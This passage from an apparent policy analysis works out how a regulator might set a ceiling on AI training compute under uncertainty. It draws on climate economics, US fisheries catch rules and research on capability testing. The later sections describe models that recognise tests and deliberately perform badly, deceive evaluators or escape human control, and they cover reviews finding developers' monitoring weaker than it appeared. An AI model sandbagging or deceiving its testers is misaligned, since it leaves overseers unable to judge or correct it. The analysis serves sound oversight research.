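In the formula, the regime loses L once the ceiling passes the danger point, however far past it the ceiling goes. Climate economists have had trouble with the same assumption. Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014), in *Operationalizing climate targets under learning*, studied a 2 °C limit on global warming when nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions. An earlier method had applied a fixed penalty to the probability of exceeding the limit. If governments then learned that meeting the limit would cost more than the penalty, their best choice under that method was to abandon it and emit as much as they liked.

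The ceiling formula has this defect too. If a catastrophe costs 100 units, a ceiling above 10^123 FLOP would score higher than the supposed best one, because the benefits would outweigh the catastrophe. Nobody could do a run of that size, so the error is harmless. But if a catastrophe costs only 5 units, a ceiling of 10^30 FLOP would score higher than a cautious one.

Neubersch and colleagues solved the problem by making the penalty grow in proportion to the overshoot. With a penalty of this kind, the regime loses k units for each order of magnitude by which the ceiling exceeds the danger point, and the best ceiling satisfies Φ(z) = 1/k. For k = 100, the regime would set the ceiling where there is a 1% chance that the danger point lies below it, whatever the width of the estimate. In the example, that ceiling is 10^23.5, and it rises to 10^25.3 if the width halves and the central estimate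 doesn't move. Perfect information is worth 4.0 units and halving the width is worth 2.0, the same as under the original formula. The value of a study in this example depends little on which of the two penalties the regime uses.

### The shape of the curve

Assuming a normal distribution is harder to defend. The best ceiling lies 2.6 widths below the centre, in the lower tail, where the regime has the least evidence about how quickly the probability of danger falls. A distribution with the same width but a fatter lower tail could justify a much lower ceiling.

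The curve also leaves out what people know about existing models. With a centre of 10^27 and a width of 1.5, it gives a 42% chance that danger begins below the size of Grok 4's training run, 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If tests had ruled that out, the regime could safely raise its ceiling to that size. It should go no further, because all the remaining probability would lie above that point. Just beyond it, the chance of danger would be about 45% per order of magnitude, and with a loss of 100 units the regime breaks even at 1% per order of magnitude.

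### Published estimates from climate policy and AI funding

Climate economists have estimated the monetary value of this kind of evidence. In *The $10 trillion value of better information about the transient climate response* (2015), Chris Hope of the University of Cambridge valued better knowledge of how fast the planet will warm. The transient climate response is the rise in global temperature after 70 years in which carbon dioxide in the atmosphere increases by 1% a year, and its traditional range is 1 to 2.8 °C. Hope used PAGE09, a model that estimates the economic cost of climate change, to compare policies with and without a narrower range.

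Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015) estimates that halving the range would be worth about $10.3 trillion if governments could adjust their emissions by 2020, and $9.7 trillion if they had to wait until 2030. Hope acknowledged that the world would gain this value only if governments used the information to choose better emission levels.

Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016), in *Real Option Value for New Measurements of Cloud Radiative Forcing*, point out that Hope does not consider how anyone would achieve the reduction in uncertainty. They start instead from particular satellite instruments and calculate how many years of measurements it would take to detect a trend with a given confidence. That time depends partly on the unknown trend itself, so nobody can guarantee how much will be learned by a given date. The estimated value of better measurements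 also depends heavily on the weight given to the future. In their earlier results for instruments that track temperature, the better instruments were worth $16.7 trillion at a discount rate of 2.5% a year, but only about $1.1 trillion at 5%.

Their criticism applies equally to the ceiling model, which assumes a study that halves the width without saying what the researchers would measure.

In *The value of information about solar geoengineering*, Harding, Belaia and Keith (2022) examined proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. They used five cases to represent their uncertainty about how well this would offset the effects of greenhouse gases, with reductions in global climate damage ranging from 45% to 99%. They used an extended version of DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy, to find the best mix of policies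 with and without knowing which case was true. Perfect information in 2020 would have been worth about $9.3 trillion. Cutting the uncertainty by a third by 2030 would be worth about $4.5 trillion, compared with roughly $2 billion for a large research programme. They say the estimates could be wrong by a factor of three or more, which would still leave the benefits far above the cost.

In Harding and colleagues' model, removing a third of the uncertainty captures about half the value of perfect information, compared with 30% in the ceiling example. Most of the value in their model comes from less climate damage, whereas most of it in the ceiling example comes from benefits that the regime no longer has to forgo. Neubersch and colleagues explain that the source of the value depends on how strict the target is. Governments that insist on a high probability of staying below 2 °C are already cutting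 emissions hard, so good news lets them cut less. If they accept a low probability, information mainly helps them avoid damage. A ceiling with a 0.5% risk resembles the strict climate target.

For a target of a 66% chance of keeping warming below 2 °C, Neubersch and colleagues estimate that learning the climate's response in 2015 instead of 2075 would be worth between 0.15% and 0.66% of consumption every year. They set the penalty for warming so that the target governments had already adopted would be optimal in their model with no prospect of learning, rather than estimating the damage directly.

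A similar calculation could show what loss a compute ceiling implies, but only if the regime stated its beliefs about where danger begins. With a central estimate of 10^27 and a width of 1.5, a ceiling of 10^24 is best when the loss is about 28 units. With a width of 1, the same ceiling is best when the loss is about 226 units. If a government announced only the ceiling, outsiders couldn't tell whether it feared an enormous catastrophe or was very unsure where danger begins.

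The nearest calculation about AI is in Cook (2022), *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*. It models a funder deciding how fast to spend on reducing the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, without knowing when AGI will arrive. The paper compares two forecasts, with median arrival dates of 2027 and 2039. If a funder who was nearly certain of the 2039 forecast became nearly certain of the 2027 one and changed plans, the model's measure of success would rise by 40%. A correction in the other direction would raise it by 20%. Cook based these figures on personal best guesses for the model's inputs.

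These figures measure the gain from correcting a mistake, which is larger than the value of information to someone who doesn't yet know whether they are mistaken. A funder who is 95% sure of the later date sees only a 5% chance of needing the correction, so perfect information would be worth roughly 0.05 × 40%, or 2%. Cook also finds that small changes in confidence have little effect on the best spending plan, especially for a funder who is initially roughly undecided between the two forecasts.

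## When a narrower estimate justifies a higher ceiling

A government can't expect research on danger-onset compute to raise its central estimate, even if it pays for the research in the hope of raising its ceiling. If a government with an estimate of 10^27 FLOP expected next year's studies to raise that estimate to 10^28 on average, it would already have reason to estimate 10^28 today. The average of the central estimates a study might produce therefore has to equal the current one.

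A regime can still think that good news is more likely than bad. In the earlier example of a 90% test, a clean result was much more likely than an alarm, but it lowered the chance of danger only from 5% to 0.6%, while an alarm raised it to 32%. Weighted by the probability of each result, these two updated chances average 5%.

The regime can expect a smaller safety margin. Suppose it accepts a 1% chance that danger begins below its ceiling. (This and the other worked examples about compute use invented numbers.) If its beliefs follow a bell curve, the ceiling has to be 2.33 widths below the central estimate. In the earlier example, a study that halves the width from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore raises this ceiling from 10^23.5 to 10^25.3 FLOP, provided the central estimate stays at 10^27.

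### A rival estimate in the lower tail

That rise also depends on the lower tail shrinking along with the rest of the distribution. Suppose instead that the study leaves experts divided. Most of the evidence now points to 10^27 with a width of 0.75, but some of it suggests that danger begins around 10^23, with a width of 1, and the regime gives this rival estimate a weight of 5%. The chance that danger begins below a ceiling of 10^c is then

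0.95 × Φ((c − 27)/0.75) + 0.05 × Φ(c − 23)

The first term is practically zero for ceilings near 10^22, so Φ(c − 23) must equal 0.2. This puts the ceiling at 10^22.2, about a twentieth of its level before the study.

Yet the distribution as a whole is narrower than before, with a standard deviation of 1.16 instead of 1.5. A regime that assumed a bell curve with this standard deviation and the new average of 10^26.8 would set its ceiling at 10^24.1. The real chance of danger below that ceiling would be 4.3%, more than four times what the regime had agreed to accept.

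| Weight on the rival estimate | Ceiling with a 1% risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25.3 |
| 0.5% | 10^25.1 |
| 1% | 10^24.6 |
| 2% | 10^23.0 |
| 5% | 10^22.2 |
| 10% | 10^21.7 |

The study justifies a higher ceiling only if the rival's weight is below about 1.4%. As that weight rises from 1% to 2%, the ceiling falls by a factor of nearly forty, because a regime that accepts a 1% risk can ignore a possibility weighted below 1% but not one weighted at 2%. A ceiling based on this rule may therefore depend on a difference that few experts could judge with any confidence.

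The example also shows that research refuting the rival can raise the ceiling far more than research narrowing the main estimate. If the regime had given the rival a 5% weight all along, halving the width of the main estimate would have raised the ceiling by only 9%, while refuting the rival would have raised it more than a thousandfold, from 10^22.2 to 10^25.3.

### Three rules for setting the ceiling

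A regime could also choose the ceiling with the highest expected payoff, as in the earlier formula, or plan for the worst case. Under a worst-case rule, it sets the ceiling just below the lowest danger-onset compute it can't rule out. A bell curve has no lowest value, so someone has to judge which values are likely enough to plan for. The table assumes that the regime can't rule out 10^22 and that a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 units, as before.

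| Rule | Before the study (width 1.5) | After it (width 0.75) | After it, with 5% on the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected payoff | 10^23.2 | 10^24.9 | 10^21.8 |
| 1% risk | 10^23.5 | 10^25.3 | 10^22.2 |
| Worst case | 10^22 | 10^22 | 10^22 |

Only the expected-payoff rule takes the benefits into account, which can lead the regime to accept a larger risk. If the rival had a weight of 3%, this rule would set the ceiling at 10^24.8, with a 3% chance of catastrophe. The next-best choice, 10^22.4, would be safer, but the benefits given up would be worth slightly more than the reduction in expected loss.

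A fixed-risk rule is easier to write into a treaty, because governments don't have to agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. But suppose the estimated chance of danger below a high ceiling is 0.9%, and a study would change the estimate to either 0.5% or 1.3%, with equal probability. Without the study, the regime can adopt the high ceiling. With it, the regime has to give up that ceiling half the time, even though the original risk was acceptable by its own standard. Good's proof that free evidence can't lower the expected payoff doesn't apply, because a regime that follows this rule isn't maximising that payoff.

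Under the worst-case rule, a narrower estimate raises the ceiling only if it rules out the worst case. Halving the estimate's range would not raise the ceiling if danger at 10^22 remained possible. A study that ruled out danger below 10^24 would raise it a hundredfold, even if the study provided no evidence about higher levels. The rule would permit very little compute if applied strictly, because experts rarely rule anything out completely.

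### How US fisheries managers allow for uncertainty

Fisheries managers on the US West Coast have used a fixed-risk rule since 2011. The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which recommends fishing limits to the federal government, starts from an estimate of each stock's overfishing limit, the catch above which fishing counts as overfishing. The catch limit is then

catch limit = overfishing limit × exp(z × sigma)

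Here sigma is the width of the estimate, in natural logarithms instead of orders of magnitude, and z depends on how large a chance of overfishing the Council accepts. The Council allows itself a chance of up to 45%, for which z is −0.126. The default sigmas, which the Council adopted for limits from 2021 onwards, come from the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019). They give these reductions in the first year after an assessment:

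| Evidence about the stock | Sigma | Reduction at a 45% risk | Reduction at a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch, age and survey data | 0.5 | 6.1% | 11.9% |
| A population model with less data, often without fish ages | 1.0 | 11.8% | 22.4% |
| Little beyond past catches | 2.0 | 22.2% | 39.8% |

The scientists based the figure of 0.5 on how much successive assessments of the same stocks had disagreed, and they set the other two values at twice and four times that. The old value for well-studied stocks was 0.36. Closer study therefore showed that the uncertainty was larger than scientists had thought, and the smallest reduction rose from 4.4% to 6.1%.

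Further changes are likely. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Draft Terms of Reference for the Groundfish Stock Assessment Review Process* (2026) would subdivide each of the first two groups by quality of evidence, with sigmas from 0.25 to 0.75 in the first and from 0.75 to 1.25 in the second. At a 45% risk, the reduction for a stock with the best evidence would be only 3.1%. The Council planned to adopt the final version in November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

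The rule also allows for evidence going out of date. For stocks in the first two groups, sigma grows each year by 7.5% of its original value until there is a new assessment. After ten years, the reduction for a well-studied stock is 10.0% instead of 6.1%. Pacific sardines reproduce quickly, so an old assessment is less informative about them. When there was no new assessment for the 2026–27 season, the scientists kept the old overfishing limit of 4,645 tonnes but paired it with the largest sigma, 2.0, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *PFMC Decision Document* (2026).

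Changes in the central estimate have often mattered more than changes in the margin. The Northwest and Southwest Fisheries Science Centers' *2025 West Coast Groundfish Stock Assessment at a Glance* (2025) reports that new data on the ages of California quillback rockfish changed scientists' view of how productive the stock is. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) shows the stock's catch limit rising from 1 tonne in 2025 to 12 tonnes in 2027, almost entirely because the estimated overfishing limit rises from 2 tonnes to 13.

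By contrast, the catch limit for shortspine thornyhead, another rockfish, fell by 68% between 2020 and 2025, according to a joint staff report by the National Marine Fisheries Service and Pacific Fishery Management Council (2025). A new assessment in 2023 reduced the margin, but it also produced a much lower overfishing limit.

A compute regime could copy the division of labour behind this rule. By law, only the Council's scientific committee can set the scientific catch limit. The committee also decides sigma, while the Council chooses the acceptable risk, so outsiders can see whether a low limit reflects poor evidence or a cautious policy. Fishery advisers still objected, in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Groundfish Advisory Subpanel Report on Adopt Stock Assessments* (2025), to a "behind-the-scenes" change that made sigma grow faster for some stocks, and said faith in the assessments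 was already at an all-time low. The joint staff report also discusses raising the maximum risk to 49.9%, which would almost eliminate the margin.

A 45% risk would be far too high for a compute ceiling. With a central estimate of 10^27 and a width of 1.5, it would put the ceiling at 10^26.8, only 0.2 orders of magnitude below the central estimate. Fishery managers can tolerate such a risk because an overfished stock can usually recover if they cut the catch in time. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Groundfish Harvest Specifications and Management Measures for 2027-28* records that the Council ended its rebuilding plan for yelloweye rockfish in 2026 because the stock had recovered.

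The fisheries formula would also fail for the rival estimate, because it describes all the uncertainty with a single width. In its draft rules, the Council acknowledges that the real uncertainty is often lopsided and asks scientists to consider this in future.

### When good news lowers the ceiling

Evidence can raise the central estimate and still justify a lower ceiling. *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty* (Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser, 2015) makes a similar argument about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5 °C. In 2013 it lowered the bottom of the range to 1.5 °C and left the top unchanged.

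This makes mild warming more plausible, but it also means that scientists know less than they had thought. Because damage rises faster than temperature, the harm from an unexpectedly hot outcome outweighs the relief from an equally unexpected cool one. Freeman and colleagues construct one distribution that fits the IPCC's 2007 statements and another that fits its 2013 statements, both with an average of 3.12 °C. Under standard assumptions, society should pay more to avoid warming with the 2013 distribution than with the 2007 one. In one version of their model, this remains true even if the 2013 average is lowered to 3.08 °C.

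The result has exceptions. If people are very risk-averse and high temperatures tend to accompany strong economic growth, more uncertainty can reduce what society should pay, because the worst warming would happen when people were richest. The analysis also leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence before acting.

The same thing happens with a compute ceiling, for a simpler reason. Under the 1% rule, each additional order of magnitude of width lowers the ceiling by 2.33 orders of magnitude. Suppose a series of models proves surprisingly harmless, so the regime raises its central estimate from 10^27 to 10^28. The surprise also shows that the regime's forecasts were poor, so it widens its estimate from 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude. The ceiling then falls slightly, from 10^23.5 to 10^23.3.

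Whether such a surprise should lower the ceiling depends on whether the tests ruled out danger up to the size of the largest model tested. If they did, the regime can cut off the lower tail of its estimate at that size, even if it is very uncertain about higher levels. If the tests could have missed something, the regime can't cut off the tail, and the extra uncertainty counts against a higher ceiling.

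### The cost of overconfidence

A regime might also wrongly believe that a study has narrowed its estimate, for example by treating several tests with the same blind spot as independent. Suppose it thinks the width is 0.75 when the evidence supports a width of 1.5. Under the 1% rule, it would set its ceiling at 10^25.3 and face a 12% risk.

With the expected-payoff rule and a loss of 100 units, the overconfident regime would lose 5.7 units of expected payoff. A regime that made the opposite mistake, acting as if the width were 1.5 when it is really 0.75, would lose only 1.5 units. So if the regime has to choose between the old ceiling and the one the study suggests, it should raise the ceiling only if it is at least 79% sure that the narrowing is real. The fisheries rule guards against overconfidence by normally having scientists use the larger of the default sigma and the assessment's own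 estimate of its uncertainty, so a model that looks unusually precise can't reduce the margin below the standard one.

Harding and colleagues found that the costs of overestimating and underestimating solar geoengineering were more evenly balanced. In one calculation, a decision-maker never discovers that their belief about the technology is wrong. Believing that it could eliminate all climate damage when it could prevent only about 40% would cost $115 trillion. The reverse mistake would cost $95 trillion.

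In a second calculation, the decision-maker learns the truth in 2050. Complete overconfidence in the technology until then would cost an average of $1.9 trillion, while a moratorium on using it would cost about $10 trillion.

These figures are a reason not to assume that the cautious choice always costs less, but they don't show that overconfidence about a compute ceiling would be no more harmful than overconfidence in the climate model. In that model, damage builds up over decades, and a government that learns of its mistake in 2050 can still change course, while a regime that allows a catastrophic AI model may never be able to.

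### Who should have to prove what?

The case for making developers prove that a higher ceiling is safe rests on this difference. A developer can delete a dangerous model, but not copies that other people have taken or that have escaped its control. MIRI suggests that waiting could also improve the evidence, because if a halt stopped progress in algorithms and data, researchers might be able to reliably predict what a given amount of compute would produce.

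However, the benefits given up under a low ceiling add up over time. In any one year, keeping the ceiling low gives up only that year's benefits, while raising it risks a permanent loss. The same reasoning applies every year, so regulators who look only one year ahead could keep a needlessly low ceiling indefinitely.

In the earlier choice between two ceilings, the high ceiling had a 5% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, so its expected loss was 50. If a safe high ceiling brings benefits of one unit a year, the expected benefits forgone under the low ceiling take about 53 years to match that loss. If the regime discounts future benefits by 3% a year, they never match it, because even a permanent stream of one unit a year is worth only about 33 units today. Faster-growing benefits would strengthen the case for the high ceiling, but human extinction would also destroy all later benefits, so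 looking further ahead increases the loss too.

In an expected-payoff calculation, the stakes determine the burden of proof. In the original example, the regime had to be about 99% sure that the high ceiling was safe. If the loss were 100 instead of 1,000, being about 91% sure would be enough. People who disagree about the burden of proof may therefore be disagreeing about how bad the catastrophe would be or how much the forbidden models would be worth.

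People may also disagree about what the ceiling is for. MIRI's main aim is to prevent superintelligence, and it hopes the danger point lies above today's best models. It notes that others, such as people worried about job losses, might want to stop AI from advancing at all. Learning that catastrophe begins only at 10^28 FLOP would give them no reason to raise the ceiling.

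## What capability tests and interpretability can show

A capability test gives a model tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity, such as breaking into a computer network, and records how well the model does. If a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP succeeds, that amount is a firm upper limit on the compute at which danger begins, at least with the methods its developer used, provided the test gives no false alarms and the tasks match the danger. If the model fails, danger may begin at a higher level, or the testers may have missed it, so lower values become less likely but remain possible.

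### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before anyone tests it. (This and the other worked examples use invented numbers.) The test has a sensitivity of 80% and never gives a false alarm. The chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the chance that the model is safe is 0.9. After a clean result, the chance that it is dangerous is

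0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90) = 2.2%

With a sensitivity of 50%, the same calculation gives 0.05 / 0.95, or 5.3%.

A clean result changes the whole distribution in the same way. Suppose the regime starts from the earlier central estimate of 10^27 FLOP with a width of 1.5, and testers then find nothing dangerous in a model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If their test has a sensitivity of 80%, the regime multiplies the probability of every value below 5 × 10^26 FLOP by 0.2, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add to 100%. The table shows the effect for a regime that accepts a 1% risk.

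| Sensitivity of the test | Chance that danger begins below 5 × 10^26 after a clean result | Ceiling with a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 42% | 10^23.5 |
| 50% | 27% | 10^23.8 |
| 80% | 13% | 10^24.2 |
| 95% | 3.5% | 10^25.2 |
| 99% | 0.7% | 10^26.7 |

Improving the test from 95% to 99% raises the ceiling almost as much as introducing a 95% test does. At 99%, the total remaining chance of danger below the tested size is less than the regime allows, so the ceiling jumps to the size of the tested model.

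If the testers had found the capability instead, the regime would drop all values above 5 × 10^26 from its distribution. The median would fall from 10^27 to 10^25.8, but the ceiling would fall only from 10^23.5 to 10^23.0, because a cautious regime has already largely allowed for a result this bad.

### Tests with the same blind spot

If three tests each detect 80% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, three clean results reduce the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 0.09%.

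Now suppose that one dangerous model in ten has a capability that none of the tests can detect. Each test detects eight-ninths of the other dangerous models, so its overall sensitivity is still 80%. One clean result leaves a 2.2% chance of danger, as before. A second reduces it to 1.2% and a third to 1.1%. More tests would leave it at about 1.1%, so they could never meet a requirement of less than 1%.

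Tests can easily share a blind spot. The same people may have designed them around the same list of threats, or the testers may all have given the model the same inadequate tools. A model might also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability on every test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, recommends separating the people who attack a model's safeguards from the people who build them, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots. The attackers could be a separate internal team or outside partners. The same separation would help with capability tests, as would other kinds of evidence, such as trials of what people achieve with a model's help.

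Testing several models of different sizes adds little reassurance beyond testing the largest. Suppose the same tests find no dangerous capabilities in models trained with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If the tests missed a capability in the largest model, they would probably have missed it in the two smaller ones too. The smaller models are more useful for showing how fast scores rise with training compute.

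### How late testers notice a danger

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) present a mathematical model of how well tests keep up with improving AI. They place all dangers on a single scale, y, and write y_t for the true level of the current AI system. A detection rate, r(y), describes how well the tests cover each part of the scale. (They call this test sensitivity, but it is a rate per unit of danger, not a probability.) The testers report the highest level of danger they detect. Tests never detect a level the system hasn't reached, so the reported level can be too low but never too high.

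For the reported level to be no higher than x, the testers have to miss everything between x and y_t. The probability of that is

F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y_t

If the rate is a constant, k, this becomes e^(−k(y_t − x)). Once the danger is well above zero, the reported level falls short of the true level by about 1/k on average. Doubling the coverage halves this bias.

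Bova and colleagues illustrate the formula with a scale from 0 to 10 and a danger threshold at 5. They compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other, and assume that danger rises by one unit per time step. On average, the better tests detect the crossing 0.5 steps after it happens, and the weaker ones 1.5 steps after. The chance that the weaker tests never detect it is just under 0.1. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these results.

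Gaps in coverage matter more than the average quality of the tests. In a second case, the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the money to design harder tests. The weaker tests now have a detection rate of 0.5 over one unit of danger and 0.1 over four units, so they miss the crossing with probability e^(−0.5 − 0.4), or about 0.4, compared with about 0.1 for the better tests. If the threshold lies above the point where coverage drops, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

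The average lag can be misleading here because it includes only the crossings that testers eventually notice. For the weaker tests, it falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 when coverage gets worse, since testers now miss many of the crossings they would have noticed late.

If testers put all their effort into the most severe dangers, they take about one step longer to detect that the threshold has been crossed, even with the better tests, and they see little of the rise towards it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. They also simulate a market in which competition makes companies cut back on new tests. The early tests track the danger well at first, but their bias grows suddenly just past the threshold. A regime could therefore appear well informed and then lack accurate information about the danger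 when it most needs it.

If each time step were an order of magnitude of compute, a lag of 1.5 steps would mean that testers first found the danger in a model trained with about thirty times as much compute as the one where it began. A regime could still treat the larger model's compute as an upper limit on danger-onset compute, but the actual onset would probably be well below it.

Anthropic's models may be a real example of a lag. In August 2026 the company published a report on the risks from its models as of July. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed one part of the report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

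Bova and colleagues' formula also implies that a clean result can support a higher ceiling than the test's average sensitivity would suggest. Suppose the chance of missing a capability is e^(−d), where d is the number of orders of magnitude by which the model exceeds danger-onset compute. A test would then miss 37% of dangers that began one order of magnitude below the model's compute, but only 5% of those that began three below. With the distribution used earlier, such a test of a 5 × 10^26 model has an average sensitivity of only 56%. Yet after a clean result the 1% ceiling is 10^24.9, higher than the 10^24.2 for a test with a uniform sensitivity of 80%. This is because a cautious ceiling depends mainly on whether danger begins at very low compute. If it does, a frontier model should be so far past that point that testers would find the danger hard to miss.

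The argument works only if capabilities become easier to detect as they grow. Bova and colleagues suggest that the detection rate for a skill such as deception might first rise and then fall, because a system that was good enough at it could deceive the testers. In that case, a test that found no dangerous capability would be least trustworthy for the most advanced models.

They have not applied the formula to real tests. After looking at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, they concluded that detection rates would be difficult to infer from these evaluations and that their own assumptions were unlikely to hold in practice. The formula shows which properties of a set of tests matter, but a regime can't yet use it to estimate the sensitivity its calculation requires.

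### Can a test show that a capability is absent?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), both then on MIRI's staff, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. Completing a task proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed with better tools, further training or a new way of using it.

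One test measured whether models can exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of them. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The first result was far below what the model could do, and nothing in it showed this.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a clean result is not strong evidence on its own. But in the worked example, a clean result from a test with 80% sensitivity reduced the chance of danger by more than three-quarters. The main difficulty is that nobody knows the test's sensitivity. Testers can measure it only on models whose capabilities they already know, and those may not resemble the model in question. If regulators assume 95% sensitivity when the truth is 50%, they will believe that a clean result has reduced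 a 10% chance of danger to about 0.6%, when the correct figure is 5.3%.

Tests can miss a model's abilities, and how much this matters depends on the danger. To assess misuse, testers only have to be better than attackers at getting a model to do harmful things. If neither can do it, the capability makes little practical difference. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could probably outperform amateurs, although perhaps not governments, and would lose their advantage if someone stole the model. A model acting on its own account might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out, or deliberately perform badly when tested. A regime could therefore trust a test that finds no ability to help novices make weapons much more than one that finds no ability to escape human control. It should keep separate probability distributions for the two risks.

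METR's experience with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this distinction. The report argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It adds that this could be wrong if hidden capabilities are stronger than the company believes, if capabilities change suddenly with scale, or if models recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report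 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but did neither.

METR doubted whether the assessment as a whole would detect danger, which is its sensitivity in the calculation. A clean result from a method that might miss danger should hardly change the regime's distribution. The tested model's limited capability is also a poor reason for confidence about larger models, because more compute is likely to remove the limits.

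In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who writes about AI risk, says that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on tests of alignment, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks it is difficult to say with confidence how large the risk could be even a few months ahead.

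### Forecasts from smaller models

Regulators who set a ceiling want to know about models that nobody has trained yet. Developers' safety policies often rely on tests for precursors, which are milder capabilities that should appear before the dangerous ones and so give warning. Barnett and Thiergart describe several ways this could fail. The gap between the precursor and the danger may be smaller than expected, so that a model crosses it between two rounds of testing. The two may appear together because they share a cause, or a research breakthrough could bypass the precursor.

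The natural response is to test a series of increasingly large models and extrapolate the trend. This relies on the assumption that capabilities improve without large jumps when compute and research effort increase gradually. Shah and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, arguing that progress in AI has not been discontinuous enough to rule it out. The assumption allows for fast progress, and the tests would still detect a rapid but continuous rise if the models were close enough together in compute.

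*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of six forecasting methods on 38 language models. The paper fitted each method to older models, then used it to predict the scores of the best newer ones on six standard tests. The typical error (root mean square) ranged from 0.082 to 0.197 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the forecast starts from | Directly to the test score | By way of users' ratings of the models | By way of a combined score on other tests |
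|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |

The most accurate forecasts were based on a model's release date, which reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. A compute ceiling has to rely on forecasts from compute, which were less accurate. Pimpale and colleagues then forecast the abilities of AI agents without using compute, because developers no longer disclosed it for most frontier models. Regulators who monitored training runs would at least have those figures.

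An error of 0.105 is not very large when converted to compute. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute takes models from 25% to 75% on some test, along the S-shaped curve that Pimpale and colleagues use. An error of 0.105 then corresponds to about 0.2 orders of magnitude of compute in the middle of the curve, and about 0.6 near the bottom, where a model might score 15.5% instead of a predicted 5%. Both are much smaller than the width of 1.5 in the earlier examples. But the error applies only to test scores, and nobody knows what score on which test would mark the beginning of danger.

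How testers set up a model can also matter more than the forecasting error. With a simple set of tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software engineering. The best public setup using the same model solved 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores for January 2026 of 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best ones. This supports Barnett and Thiergart's point about upper bounds, since a forecast that is accurate for one setup may be far too low for another.

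Later evidence suggests that errors grow as forecasters look further ahead. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares several ways of predicting a new model's capabilities from a group of reference models. For nearly all of them, the error was larger when the new model was further beyond the strongest reference model. The exception was pairwise judging, which compares models' answers two at a time. Even this method underestimated how good the reasoning models of early 2025 would be at mathematics, and every method's accuracy varied substantially between periods.

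Rare failures are harder to forecast than average scores. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extrapolated from 44 prompts to the highest risk score that a model would reach in a much larger deployment. The score was the probability that the model would begin its answer with a term from a list of unwanted terms. At the deployment size where each model's forecasts were worst, the typical forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the factor was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the one with a billion parameters and 246 for the one with 27 billion. These are errors in probability, so they don't translate directly into compute, but they are a reason not to trust a small sample to reveal the worst that a model will do.

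Forecasts of ordinary abilities could still help a regime keep its ceiling up to date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global limit on training compute. It rejects tests of dangerous capabilities as the main trigger for a halt because they can't cover unknown dangers. But it would use a broad set of ability tests to adjust the limit whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. Al Ramiah and colleagues say the limit would need a substantial safety margin until testing improves.

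### Predicting an ability that no model has yet

Forecasting a capability works best once models have begun to succeed at it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, distinguish this from the case in which every existing model performs no better than chance. In that case, there may be no trend to extend. On some tasks, models perform at chance over a wide range of sizes and start to improve only beyond a certain size. Better scoring removes the apparent jump in some cases, but Snell and colleagues still found a jump on two standard tests when they scored models by the probability assigned to the correct answer.

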